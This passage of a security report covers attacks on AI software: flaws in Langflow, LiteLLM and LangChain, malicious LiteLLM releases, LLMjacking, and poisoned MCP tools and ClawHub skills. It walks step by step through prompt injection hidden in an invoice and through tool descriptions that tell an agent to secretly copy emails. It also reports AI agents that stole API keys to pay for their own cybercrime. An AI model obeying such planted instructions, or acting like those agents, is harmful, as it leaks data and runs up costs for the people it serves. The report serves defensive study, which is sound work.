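Langflow's developers have struggled to close this route. Later versions checked public flows against a list of forbidden components, but the list omitted several that can run code. The omission caused another flaw, CVE-2026-13448, which affected versions up to 1.10.1, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-13448*. In August 2026 CISA added another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-9198, to its catalogue, as ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) reports.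 An attacker without an account could exploit it by combining several of Langflow's functions. Because Langflow exists to run code that its users supply, its developers can't forbid code altogether and have to control who may supply it at every point where a flow can enter.

Fast attacks are also common outside AI software. Sysdig cites data from the Zero Day Clock, which tracks more than 83,000 vulnerabilities, showing that the median time to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to a matter of hours in 2024. Sysdig also says that organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a fix. The company sells tools that detect attacks in progress, so it has an interest in showing that updates come too late. Its argument holds for Langflow, because even a company that installed every update on the first day would have been vulnerable for four weeks.

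### LiteLLM and the limits of a clean version

In spring 2026, LiteLLM's developers handled a flaw in their gateway, CVE-2026-42208, in a safer order. A researcher reported it through the company's bug bounty programme, which pays people who find security problems, and the developers released a corrected version before publishing the advisory. Attackers who read the advisory could still target companies that hadn't updated, but those companies had an update to install.

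The flaw was an SQL injection in the code that checks a caller's access key. The gateway looks up each key in a database, and an attacker could send text in place of a key that would become part of the database command. Since this happened during the check, the attacker presumably didn't need a valid key.

The SQL injection flaw affected LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. In March, after attackers published malicious versions of its package, LiteLLM compared older releases with their source code, looked for signs of the malware and published a list of clean versions. Nobody had tampered with the listed versions, but eight of them contained the SQL injection flaw, including 1.82.6, which LiteLLM gave as an example of a safe version to pin. A company that delays updates to avoid malicious releases also keeps accidental flaws for longer.

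LiteLLM's other recent flaws were harder for an outsider to use:

- CVE-2026-30623 let a caller make the gateway run commands through its feature for adding MCP servers. The weakness came from a shared component, Anthropic's software kit for MCP, which runs whatever command a program hands it. The attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key, and since the fix, only administrators can use the feature.
- CVE-2026-35029 also required a valid key. An employee, or anyone who had stolen an employee's key, could have exploited it.
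- CVE-2026-35030 allowed attackers to bypass the login. LiteLLM rated it critical, but it affected only companies that had turned on an optional login method.

To judge these flaws, the insurer would need to know which features it had turned on and who held a key, as well as the severity ratings.

### When the model's answer triggers the flaw

In December 2025, the maintainers of LangChain, a widely used open-source framework for AI applications, disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-68664. An attacker could exploit it by getting the model to deliver harmful data, whereas Langflow's attackers sent their code straight to the server.

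LangChain can save objects such as messages as text and load them again later. It marks its own objects with a reserved label, which the loading code uses to identify what to rebuild. The saving code failed to change ordinary data that contained the same label, so the loading code could treat an attacker's data as one of LangChain's own objects. Depending on the application's settings, this could expose secrets stored on the server or create objects that the developers never intended.

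Some of the data that LangChain saved came from the model, including extra fields attached to its answers. An attack on the insurer could work like this:

1. A claimant hides an instruction in an invoice.
2. The model follows it and includes the reserved label in a field of its answer.
3. The framework saves the answer, for example in a record of the conversation.
4. Another part of the assistant loads the record and rebuilds the attacker's object.

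The prompt injection only has to make the model output some unusual text, and the ordinary deserialisation flaw in the last step then causes the damage. A rule that stops the model from using dangerous tools might not help, because the model never calls a tool. LangChain's fix protects the saving step and restricts what the loading code will rebuild. Developers need to treat any model's output as untrusted, because a stranger may have determined what it contains.

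### What two studies of reported flaws found

Most published flaws in AI software are of familiar kinds. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub's security advisories for terms related to language models and found 295 published between January 2025 and January 2026, affecting 133 packages. The most common weakness was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by unsafe deserialisation and command injection, with 22 each. SQL injection appeared 11 times. At the time of the study, about a fifth of the advisories had no fix.

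The researchers found no new kind of coding weakness specific to language models. This partly reflects their method, because advisories classify flaws with a standard list of coding weaknesses, which isn't designed to show whether a model was involved. To look for that, two researchers read a random sample of 100 advisories and labelled them with a list of ten language-model risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Each advisory could have several labels:

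| Risk | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency (too much autonomy or too many permissions) | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Disclosure of sensitive information | 17 |
| Uncontrolled use of resources | 17 |
| Unsafe handling of the model's output | 12 |
| Poisoned data or models | 7 |
| Weaknesses in embeddings | 1 |

Every advisory in the sample describes a flaw in a package that other people install, so the supply-chain label fits many of them almost by definition. The 44 cases with that label don't mean that attackers compromised a supplier 44 times. Overlaps between labels are more informative. Ten advisories combined prompt injection with unsafe handling of the model's output, and in seven of those the system also had excessive agency. In one case, an attacker's prompt could change the values that a model passed to a tool, and the system ran those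 values as a command.

Advisories cover only formally reported problems. Of the 312,868 developer discussions that Nguyen and colleagues collected, only 320 had a link to a CVE number. The researchers sorted the issues in their sample of 753 posts into four themes. A post could contain several issues, so the shares below are calculated from the issue counts.

| Theme | Issues | Share |
|---|---|---|
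| System and software | 945 | 62% |
| External tools and dependencies | 339 | 22% |
| Model inputs and outputs | 164 | 11% |
| Data | 77 | 5% |

Nguyen and colleagues define security broadly. The largest group within the first theme is 325 compatibility problems, such as crashes caused by an unsupported file type, which few companies would call attacks. Without them, system and software issues make up 52% of the total, still well ahead of issues with models and data. The projects in the study came from a list of models compiled in January 2025, before many companies used agents, so a newer sample might contain more prompt injection.

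Neither study measures how often attackers succeed. Prompt injections usually don't lead to advisories, because a new package version can't fix them. Even so, the studies suggest that ordinary security work, such as checking inputs and avoiding pickle, would remove many of the reported flaws in AI software.

### Servers left open to the internet

A fault in the code affects everyone who runs the faulty version, and the maintainers can fix it for all of them. Some servers are instead vulnerable because of how a company set them up, for example by leaving them open to the internet without a login. Such a mistake affects only that company and usually gets no CVE number, and an update may not fix it. Developers seem to discuss both kinds of problem about equally often. In Nguyen and colleagues' sample, 23% of posts concerned flaws that let attackers run code or misuse an application, and 22%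 concerned deployment and infrastructure.

One of those posts was about ComfyUI, an open-source program for generating images. Users had started it with an option that accepts connections from any network, apparently without realising what this did. According to the post, more than 1,000 installations were exposed to the internet, and attackers could take them over completely.

Oligo searched the internet for ZeroMQ connections and found thousands, all unencrypted. Some clearly belonged to inference servers in commercial use. But many other kinds of software use ZeroMQ, and an open connection is dangerous only if the program behind it handles messages unsafely. The two figures show that exposed AI servers are easy to find, but they don't give a reliable total.

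It isn't always clear whether a weakness comes from the software or from how it was deployed. When Langflow published its March advisory, its default settings automatically logged in every visitor with full administrator rights. This is convenient for someone trying the program on a laptop, but on a public server it let an attacker create a public flow and exploit CVE-2026-33017 through it, even if the company had never published one. Both the developers' choice of default and the company's decision to put the server on the internet contributed to the risk. Sysdig suggests that data science teams often install such tools outside the normal security review and may be slower to update them.

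The insurer could keep its gateway, inference server and framework on a private network and require a login for each. This would have blocked the attacks that Sysdig recorded, including during the four weeks when Langflow had no working fix. It wouldn't stop an employee with a valid key. It also wouldn't stop an attack like the one on LangChain, because the insurer's own website passes the claimant's invoice to the model.

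## How attackers publish malicious versions of genuine AI packages

To exploit a flaw in a gateway, an attacker has to find a company's server and break into it. If the attacker can publish a new version of the gateway instead, companies will install the malicious code themselves. Attackers did this twice in 2026 with LiteLLM, the open-source gateway, which PyPI users install about 15 to 20 million times a week.

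Most malware on PyPI comes in new packages, many with names that imitate popular ones, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). A careful developer can avoid these by checking the name, but checking doesn't help when attackers add malware to a package people already use. If the malware steals other developers' publishing credentials, the attackers can use them to compromise more packages.

### March: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

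LiteLLM's release pipeline ran Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities. On 19 March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP used aqua-bot, an automated account with permission to publish Trivy, to release a malicious version. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action, the component that runs the scanner inside other projects' pipelines. A tag is a readable label, such as a version number, that points to one revision of the code. Anyone with enough access can point it to another revision, so a pipeline that asked for a familiar version of Trivy could receive the malicious one.

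The LiteLLM pipeline didn't pin Trivy to an exact version, according to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). When the malicious version of Trivy ran there, it copied the project's PyPI access token (a secret that works like a password for software) and sent it to the attackers. Scanning code doesn't require permission to publish it, but the pipeline left the token where the scanner could read it. In LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the company says only that it believes Trivy was the most likely origin. PyPI's staff, who worked with LiteLLM on the recovery, also trace the token's exposure to Trivy.

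At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and soon afterwards they did the same with 1.82.8. This meant they didn't have to change the source code on GitHub or run the project's pipeline. Neither version had a matching release on GitHub, but installers don't check for that.

The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) reports that Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, found the malware after it crashed inside his code editor, Cursor. The attackers had caused the crash by mistake. Version 1.82.8 launched an extra Python process whenever Python started, and each extra process launched another, until they overloaded the computer. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) dates the discovery to 11:48 UTC. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the GitHub discussion of the malware with automated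 posts and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it. They also changed a repository's description to "teampcp owns BerriAI", naming the company that develops LiteLLM.

### Code that runs whenever Python starts

In version 1.82.7, the malware was in the file that runs the gateway's server, so it ran only when a program loaded that file. Version 1.82.8 contained the same malware and added a startup file, which made the malware run in many more situations.

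Before running a program, Python checks the folder of installed packages for files whose names end in ".pth". These files normally list extra folders where Python should look for code. But Python runs any line in them that begins with "import", so an attacker can use one line to start a whole program. Python also tries to load a module called sitecustomize, which lets administrators apply the same settings to every program.

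The October release used both features. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) summarises an analysis by the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security, which found three files in the package that were missing from the source code on GitHub. The first, a .pth file, loaded the second, a program for collecting passwords and keys. The third, a sitecustomize file, helped run remote-access malware in the background.

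Malware in a startup file can steal a company's passwords even if the company never uses LiteLLM. An analyst at the insurer might try out an agent framework that installs LiteLLM as one of its own dependencies. The malware would then run the next time the analyst started any Python program in the same environment. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) lists nine AI tools that depend directly on LiteLLM, including CrewAI, DSPy and Browser-Use.

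Startup files also make the malware awkward to remove. The usual installer, pip, is a Python program, so using it to uninstall the package starts the malware again. LiteLLM told users to delete the malicious files from the command line first, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.

### October: an exposed key that nobody revoked

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. It stopped relying on a permanent PyPI token, signed its container images and allowed releases only with approval from an account tied to one laptop in its office. In October, an attacker got around these measures by taking control of the release process itself. LiteLLM's director of security and one of its engineers explained how in a report of 23 October, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026).

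On 27 May, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to its installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool for running AI agents that propose code changes. The company quickly noticed the mistake, replaced the published version and identified the exposed keys it needed to revoke, but it never revoked the master key. Replacing the file couldn't make the key secret again, because anyone who had seen it could have kept a copy.

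The agents needed a GitHub token to submit their changes. LiteLLM could have given them one with narrow permissions, but it used a token from an owner of its GitHub organisation, who had full access to every repository. On 10 October, more than four months after the leak, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copied the owner's token. GitHub issues this kind of token after a two-factor login and doesn't ask for the second factor again when someone uses the token to make sensitive changes.

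The attacker then added code to LiteLLM's internal repositories that made the repositories' automated workflows send out any secrets they could read. These included GitHub tokens belonging to two engineers with maintainer rights, as well as credentials for several other internal systems. On those systems, the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI model providers.

To publish malware under LiteLLM's name, the attacker had to make the release process build different code. They had prepared a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, whose name differs from the genuine BerriAI/litellm only by a hyphen. They first submitted the change to the release process for review but couldn't get approval. They then used the owner's token to turn off the genuine repository's protections and made the change directly.

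The release still needed approval. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed the office-laptop rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that someone with an owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. The relaxed rule made the attack less conspicuous, but the attacker could probably have succeeded without the change.

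The pipeline fetched the code from the lookalike repository, built it, signed it and published it as version 1.107.0. The signature was genuine because LiteLLM's own pipeline had made it, so a customer who checked it would have found nothing wrong. But *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the build records for the container image named the lookalike repository. Someone who compared that name with the real one could have noticed the extra hyphen.

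LiteLLM first suspected that the tokens came from the logs of an internal gateway exposed to the internet, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in text that a gateway may record. The report of 23 October replaces that theory, but LiteLLM did see tokens leak in this way, so companies that log full model responses still have reason to check those logs for tokens. According to the company's first account, the attacker also deleted workflow records, which limited the evidence available to investigators. The final report is LiteLLM's investigation of itself, but it is unflattering to the company, which makes it easier to believe.

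### What the malware collected

The March malware searched for passwords and keys in the places where developers and servers usually keep them. Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* lists its targets as cloud logins, database passwords, SSH keys (used to log in to other computers), settings for release pipelines and cryptocurrency wallets. If the malware found Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, it tried to start a container with extensive permissions on each machine. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* describes how it also installed a background service that kept checking for more programs to run.

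The October malware had 16 modules for collecting data. It searched for saved browser passwords and cookies, and for the login files of Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. It also contained a query to extract the company's model provider keys and model settings from LiteLLM's database. Once an hour, the remote-access part read a file on GitHub to get the address of the attacker's server, then downloaded code from that server and ran it. The attacker could direct infected machines to a new server by editing the GitHub file, without publishing another package.

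*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for PyTorch users, explains that this database makes a gateway's server a valuable target because it holds the keys for every provider. On the insurer's gateway, an attacker might also find cloud logins and the password to its spending records.

The HackerNoon contributor believes that the March attackers chose LiteLLM because it had access to so many keys. The evidence is thin, because they could publish their version of LiteLLM only after its pipeline happened to run the malicious scanner. The same campaign also hit telnyx, a package for phone and messaging services, which is not a gateway to AI models. The October attacker's motive is clearer, since they wrote a query for LiteLLM's database and searched its maker's systems for model keys.

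### Exposure times and downloads

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads from PyPI | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official container images | Unaffected | Malicious for 2 hours 34 minutes |
| Loaded the malware | LiteLLM's server file; in 1.82.8, also any start of Python | Any start of Python |

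Sources differ on how long the March versions were available. LiteLLM's statement says about 40 minutes, and its chief executive and chief technology officer later repeated that figure (Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*). Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, which would mean almost three hours. The table uses PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes because PyPI carried out the quarantine. PyPI counts 1 hour 19 minutes from the upload to the first report and another 1 hour 12 minutes until the quarantine, with the one-minute difference due to rounding. If the packages had been available for only 40 minutes, they would have been gone before anyone reported them.

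The download count also fits PyPI's timing of 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI estimates that users normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 installations of all versions, far fewer than the 119,000 downloads of the malicious ones. PyPI's longer period would produce about 258,000. The malicious versions would make up 46% of those, in line with PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the newest version automatically. The 119,000 downloads are for LiteLLM alone. The malicious telnyx release, which PyPI reports separately, stayed up for 3 hours 42 minutes.

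*How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) attributes the October count of 49,000 downloads to Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, which used public download data from ClickPy. LiteLLM had about 23 million downloads a week by then, according to figures from the security company Socket cited by Help Net Security. At that rate, users would have installed LiteLLM about 237,000 times while the malicious version was available, so roughly a fifth of those installations fetched that version. The smaller share might mean more users had begun to pin versions or delay updates after March. But PyPI and Wiz may have counted downloads differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

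Neither count shows how many people or companies were affected. A company's automated tests may download the same package hundreds of times a day, while an engineer may download it once and build it into an image that runs on many servers. In October the official container images were also malicious, and the PyPI figure presumably excludes them. Martin (2026) writes in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but download counts can't establish that.

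In March the official container images were safe because LiteLLM had pinned the packages in them. In October the compromised pipeline also built the images, including those tagged "latest" and "main-stable". LiteLLM removed these images almost an hour after PyPI had blocked the package, because it first had to wake the employees with access to the image registry. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise registry weren't affected.

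### How criminals use stolen AI credentials

Removing a malicious package doesn't recover what it has already stolen. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive from the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon's cloud service, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Help Net Security reports that another company, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at nearly 2,500.

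These figures don't show how many companies were broken into. A domain might appear in the archive because of one employee's login or a contractor's settings file, and some of the credentials could have expired. Corgea (2026), a company that sells software security tools, also warns that it is easy to read too much into the August figures. It notes that the two original versions are still the only LiteLLM files confirmed as malicious in the March attack. But the archive does show that data from the attack was still circulating five months later, so companies that hadn't replaced their keys by then were still at risk.

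The October attacker moved much faster. Martin reports Wiz's finding that, within about four and a half hours of uploading the package, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models each account could use. Criminals who find working access can run models on the victim's account or sell the access to others, a practice called LLMjacking. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

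Stolen AI access can leave victims with large bills. Google's threat researchers and its Mandiant division responded to several such cases in 2026, some with charges of over $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total. In one, an attacker made more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours and left the victim owing almost $1 million. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a market in which some groups steal keys and others resell the access. One reseller, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, while comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. Google's researchers think Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys.

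In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Wiz researchers Read and McCarthy (2026) tracked the use of two company keys stolen from AI development platforms in October. Neither theft involved the LiteLLM packages. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested both keys with a single request to a Claude model. For the next few days, each key received only 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently to check that it still worked. Four days after the first test, the attacker tried one of the keys on models from many companies, then made about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, roughly seven a second. About 90% succeeded. The company then disabled the key.

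A stolen key can also help an attacker steal others. Amazon found AI agents that searched the internet for exposed AI applications, including LiteLLM gateways, and copied their keys. The agents then used those keys to pay for the models they ran on. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that the campaign began on 3 October and lasted about a month, until Amazon's decoy servers captured the agents' records. The records listed hundreds of targets, but Amazon cautions that the agents may not have broken into all of them. This campaign also had no reported connection with the malicious packages.

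LLMjacking could also interrupt the insurer's service. Model providers limit how much each account may use, and in one of Google's cases a reseller's customers used up the victim's allowance. If that happened to the insurer, its assistant could not send difficult claims to the commercial model, even though nobody had tampered with the assistant.

### Mini Shai-Hulud and the Mistral package

On 11 May 2026, researchers at Aikido Security discovered a larger campaign, which they called Mini Shai-Hulud. The attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, according to LiteLLM, which checked whether the attack affected its own product. One of the PyPI packages was mistralai, the official package for using Mistral AI's models. TeamPCP published version 2.4.6, which Mistral had never released.

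The campaign's name recalls Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm in 2025. Such a worm searches an infected developer's computer for publishing tokens and uses them to add itself to the developer's packages. Other developers install those packages, and the process repeats. The outbreak grows as long as each infection leads, on average, to more than one other. In March, TeamPCP had taken five days to get from Trivy to LiteLLM, using stolen credentials to attack one project after another. A worm automates those steps, so it can reach many projects before their maintainers can warn each other.

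The number of packages is a poor measure of harm, since many npm packages have few users and LiteLLM alone had more than 119,000 downloads of its malicious versions in March. The Mistral malware also ran only if a program imported the package, whereas LiteLLM 1.82.8 did not require this. LiteLLM's users were safe from the Mistral malware even if they used Mistral's models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the incident explains that the gateway contacts Mistral's service directly over the web and never loads the mistralai package. LiteLLM had an interest in reassuring its customers, but anyone can check this claim in its public source code.

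Mini Shai-Hulud also affected Lightning AI, which runs a platform for AI developers. In October, Lightning AI disclosed another incident and attributed it to stolen credentials. Read and McCarthy mention both attacks but don't establish a link between them. According to Martin, Australian police have since charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP. LiteLLM hasn't identified the October attacker.

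### No reported changes to model behaviour

No published analysis of the LiteLLM attacks reports that the malware altered a model's answers, weights or instructions. Cory Michal, security chief of the software company AppOmni, told ITPro that the March attack was more serious than "just an abuse of model behavior", referring to the stolen credentials and the malware left on victims' machines. The consultant Mark Neely wrote that the October incident "involved no model at all" (*The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, 2026).

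The October attacker could probably also have changed a gateway's answers or routing rules, because the remote-access malware could run code. Researchers studied the package, so they could see what it did on arrival but not every command the attacker may later have sent to infected machines. Stolen keys are easy to sell, while profiting from an altered insurance assessment requires some knowledge of the insurer and a claim to submit.

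An insurer that had installed version 1.107.0 would therefore need to replace its keys, rebuild the gateway on a clean machine, and compare the routing rules with a copy saved before 21 October. The insurer would also be wise to have claims handlers recheck a sample of the payments the assistant approved while the malware was present.

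## Third-party tools and skills that AI agents load

A malicious package can steal a company's keys without involving the company's AI model. Someone who writes a tool for agents can also manipulate the model, because agents choose tools by reading descriptions that the tools' authors supply.

When the insurer's assistant connects to its email server, the server returns a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the values it needs, such as a recipient and a subject. The framework adds this list to the model's input. If a description fits the task, the model outputs a request to use that tool, and the server runs the tool's code. The model doesn't normally see the code, so it relies on the author's description of what the tool does.

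A skill is a downloadable bundle of instructions, often with scripts, that gives an agent a new ability. Its main file, SKILL.md, begins with a name and a description, and the agent loads the rest only if the description seems useful for the task (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026, *ClawHub Security Signals*). Skills run on the user's own computer, whereas MCP servers often run on another company's. Installing a skill typically gives it all the rights of the user's account (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Do Not Mention This to the User*).

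### Misleading descriptions and later changes

Suppose the insurer adds a currency converter for claims from abroad. The converter's code only multiplies two numbers, so a scan of it would find nothing wrong, but its description includes an instruction to copy every outgoing email to a certain address "for compliance". The model reads this along with the other tools' descriptions and may follow it, as it may follow a hidden line in an invoice. It would then send the copies through the insurer's genuine email tool, and might do so even while handling a claim that involves no foreign currency.

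Security researchers call this tool poisoning. An attacker can also change a tool after a company has approved it. An MCP server supplies its descriptions when an application connects, so whoever runs the server can replace an accurate description with a malicious one. Koc and colleagues cite an earlier study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, which found that developers could similarly change the server behind a skill after Amazon had approved it.

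### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 the security company Koi found what it describes as the first malicious MCP server in real use. The server, an npm package called postmark-mcp, let an assistant send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Postmark had its own MCP server on GitHub but confirms that it had not published one on npm. Someone else copied the code and published it there under the same name.

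The first 15 versions worked as users expected. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, version 1.0.16 came out on 17 September. It added a single line of code that put an extra address in the BCC field of every email, so the attacker received a copy that the other recipients couldn't see. Those emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. Koi thinks the address's domain was another of the developer's projects.

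The package added the extra recipient after the model made its request, then reported that it had sent the email. A log of the model's requests would therefore have looked normal. If the insurer had used this package, a rule restricting mail to the address on the policy record would have helped only when applied to the finished email.

Nobody knows how many organisations the package affected. Koi, which sells protection against such packages, reports 1,500 downloads a week and guesses, without giving evidence, that 20% of these represented active users, or about 300 organisations. Assuming each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, it estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen daily. ThaiCERT reports just over 1,643 downloads in total. The two download figures are compatible if the total covers only about a week, but neither shows how many organisations used the package.

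The developer didn't answer Koi's questions and deleted the package from npm. The deletion prevented new installations, but existing copies kept working, so users had to remove the package themselves.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, runs on its user's computer, where it can run commands, change files and use the network. VirusTotal (2026), Google's malware-scanning service, warned that an attack through OpenClaw could affect the entire machine unless the user isolated the agent. Most users find skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. To publish there, an attacker needed only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

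Around the end of January, a researcher at Koi used an OpenClaw agent to help examine all 2,857 skills on the site. Koi (2026) reports that 341 were malicious, 335 of them from one campaign it named ClawHavoc. Many of the malicious skills were advertised as tools for tracking cryptocurrency wallets, summarising YouTube videos or connecting to Google's office software.

Most of the ClawHavoc skills relied on tricking users into installing another program, which the documentation listed as a prerequisite. On Windows, the program came in a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners couldn't open. On a Mac, users had to paste in a terminal command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, malware that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer collects saved passwords, browser data, login keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

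Two of the other six skills had working code for searching a betting market, but also a hidden line that gave the attacker control of the computer during an ordinary search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's settings file, where users keep their access keys, to an outside server. Kaspersky notes in a forecast reported by IT-Online that password-stealing malware now also looks for MCP server settings and agents' keys.

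OpenClaw's creator added a way for users to report skills within a day or two of Koi's audit, according to Secure Blink. OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal to scan every skill on its marketplace, ClawHub, which had about 5,705 at the time. ClawHub blocked downloads of skills classified as malicious and put warnings on suspicious ones, according to Cyber Security News' *OpenClaw Partners with VirusTotal to Secure AI Agent Skill Marketplace*. OpenClaw described the scanning as only "one layer" of defence. It also appointed a security adviser.

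Some malicious skills still got through. Unit 42 found one whose author had made it too large for the scanners to check, and two that delivered password stealers for Macs. Two more used the agent to make money. Unit 42 classifies one as affiliate injection, which earns commission from links or codes the user didn't choose, and the other as front-running, or trading ahead of an order you already know about. OpenClaw has since also started running NVIDIA's analysis tool on every skill.

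### Malicious tools and careless ones

Honest developers can also write tools with flaws that attackers can exploit. One example is CVE-2026-30623, which came from Anthropic's MCP software kit and let anyone with a valid LiteLLM key run commands on the gateway.

Nobody had planted this weakness, and a list of malicious tools wouldn't include Anthropic's kit. Companies that used the affected version of LiteLLM needed to update it and check whether anyone had exploited the flaw, while those that used postmark-mcp had to remove it and replace any passwords or keys that had appeared in their emails.

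*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) classifies skills by intent and harm. A skill is malicious if its author meant to compromise the user, risky if its author had a legitimate purpose but the skill could still cause damage, and suspicious if the researchers can't determine its author's intent. Some risky skills, for example, tell an agent to follow comments on a proposed code change, which could contain a stranger's instructions.

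### How many skills are malicious

This distinction changes the results of one of the largest measurements. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from two public indexes other than ClawHub. They searched the code and instructions for suspicious patterns, ran the 4,287 matches in isolated containers with fake access keys, and recorded suspicious activity from 762. Two researchers examined those by hand and classified 157 as malicious, with an estimated precision of 99.6%.

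Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 and confirmed only 95. They judged 34 to be harmless and classed the other 28 as risky or suspicious. By this stricter standard, 39% of the original list were false alarms.

*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative later count, based on 66,157 ClawHub skills collected on 20 April. The researchers' scanner uses a language model to translate a skill's written instructions into simple program statements, such as "read this file" or "send this data". It then connects these statements to the skill's scripts and traces where sensitive data goes. The scanner flagged 2,473 skills. The researchers ran all of them, reviewed the evidence by hand and confirmed 627 as malicious.

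About three-quarters of the scanner's flags therefore weren't confirmed. On a separate test set, half malicious and half harmless, the scanner caught 95.2% of the malicious skills on average. Its reported accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged about 24% of the harmless ones, whereas on ClawHub the unconfirmed flags amounted to only 2.8% of the skills not confirmed as malicious. The test set may have been harder than ClawHub because it included harmless skills from collections built to study attacks.

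| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, ClawHub, 16 February | More than 10,700 | 824 | Up to 7.7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, ClawHub, 20 April | 66,157 | 627 | 0.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, two other indexes, January | 98,380 | 157, of which Yang and colleagues confirmed 95 | 0.16%, or 0.10% |

ClawHub's share of malicious skills fell partly because honest developers published tens of thousands of skills and the marketplace removed some malicious ones. The counting methods also differ. The security company Antiy attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts by 5 February, more than Koi had found 11 days later. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender estimate that 17% of skills were malicious in the first few weeks.

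Zhao and colleagues counted 627 malicious skills, 88% of them published by two accounts. By 15 July, ClawHub had removed everything those accounts had published, and only 23 of the 627 skills were still identifiable on the site. Removing a few accounts can therefore clear most known malicious skills, but an attacker could open a new account and publish again.

### Why code scanners miss instructions in prose

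A conventional scanner checks code for signs of harm, such as a function that runs commands or an address known to distribute malware. An attacker who writes "upload the customer's file to this site for validation" in a skill needs no code, because the agent already has tools for reading and sending files. As with prompt injection, rewording the instruction can get it past a list of forbidden phrases.

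In other cases, neither a skill's instructions nor its code looks harmful alone. Zhao and colleagues describe a skill for editing PowerPoint files whose instructions required the agent to finish by running a backup script, which sent the finished presentation to an outside server. The instructions alone describe an ordinary backup, and the script alone doesn't stand out because many legitimate scripts upload files. The server's name matches SkillJect, an academic attack on skills, so the skill may have been a research demonstration.

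Yang and colleagues measured the difference on a set of malicious skills written mainly in prose. Using fixed rules alone, Cisco's skill-scanner caught 7.5% of them and NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught 11.8%. When the same tools also used the language model Qwen3.6, they caught 96.8% and 64.5%. The next table gives results for all seven of their datasets, which contain 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, many written for testing.

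| Detector | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skill-scanner, rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| SkillSpector, rules only | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

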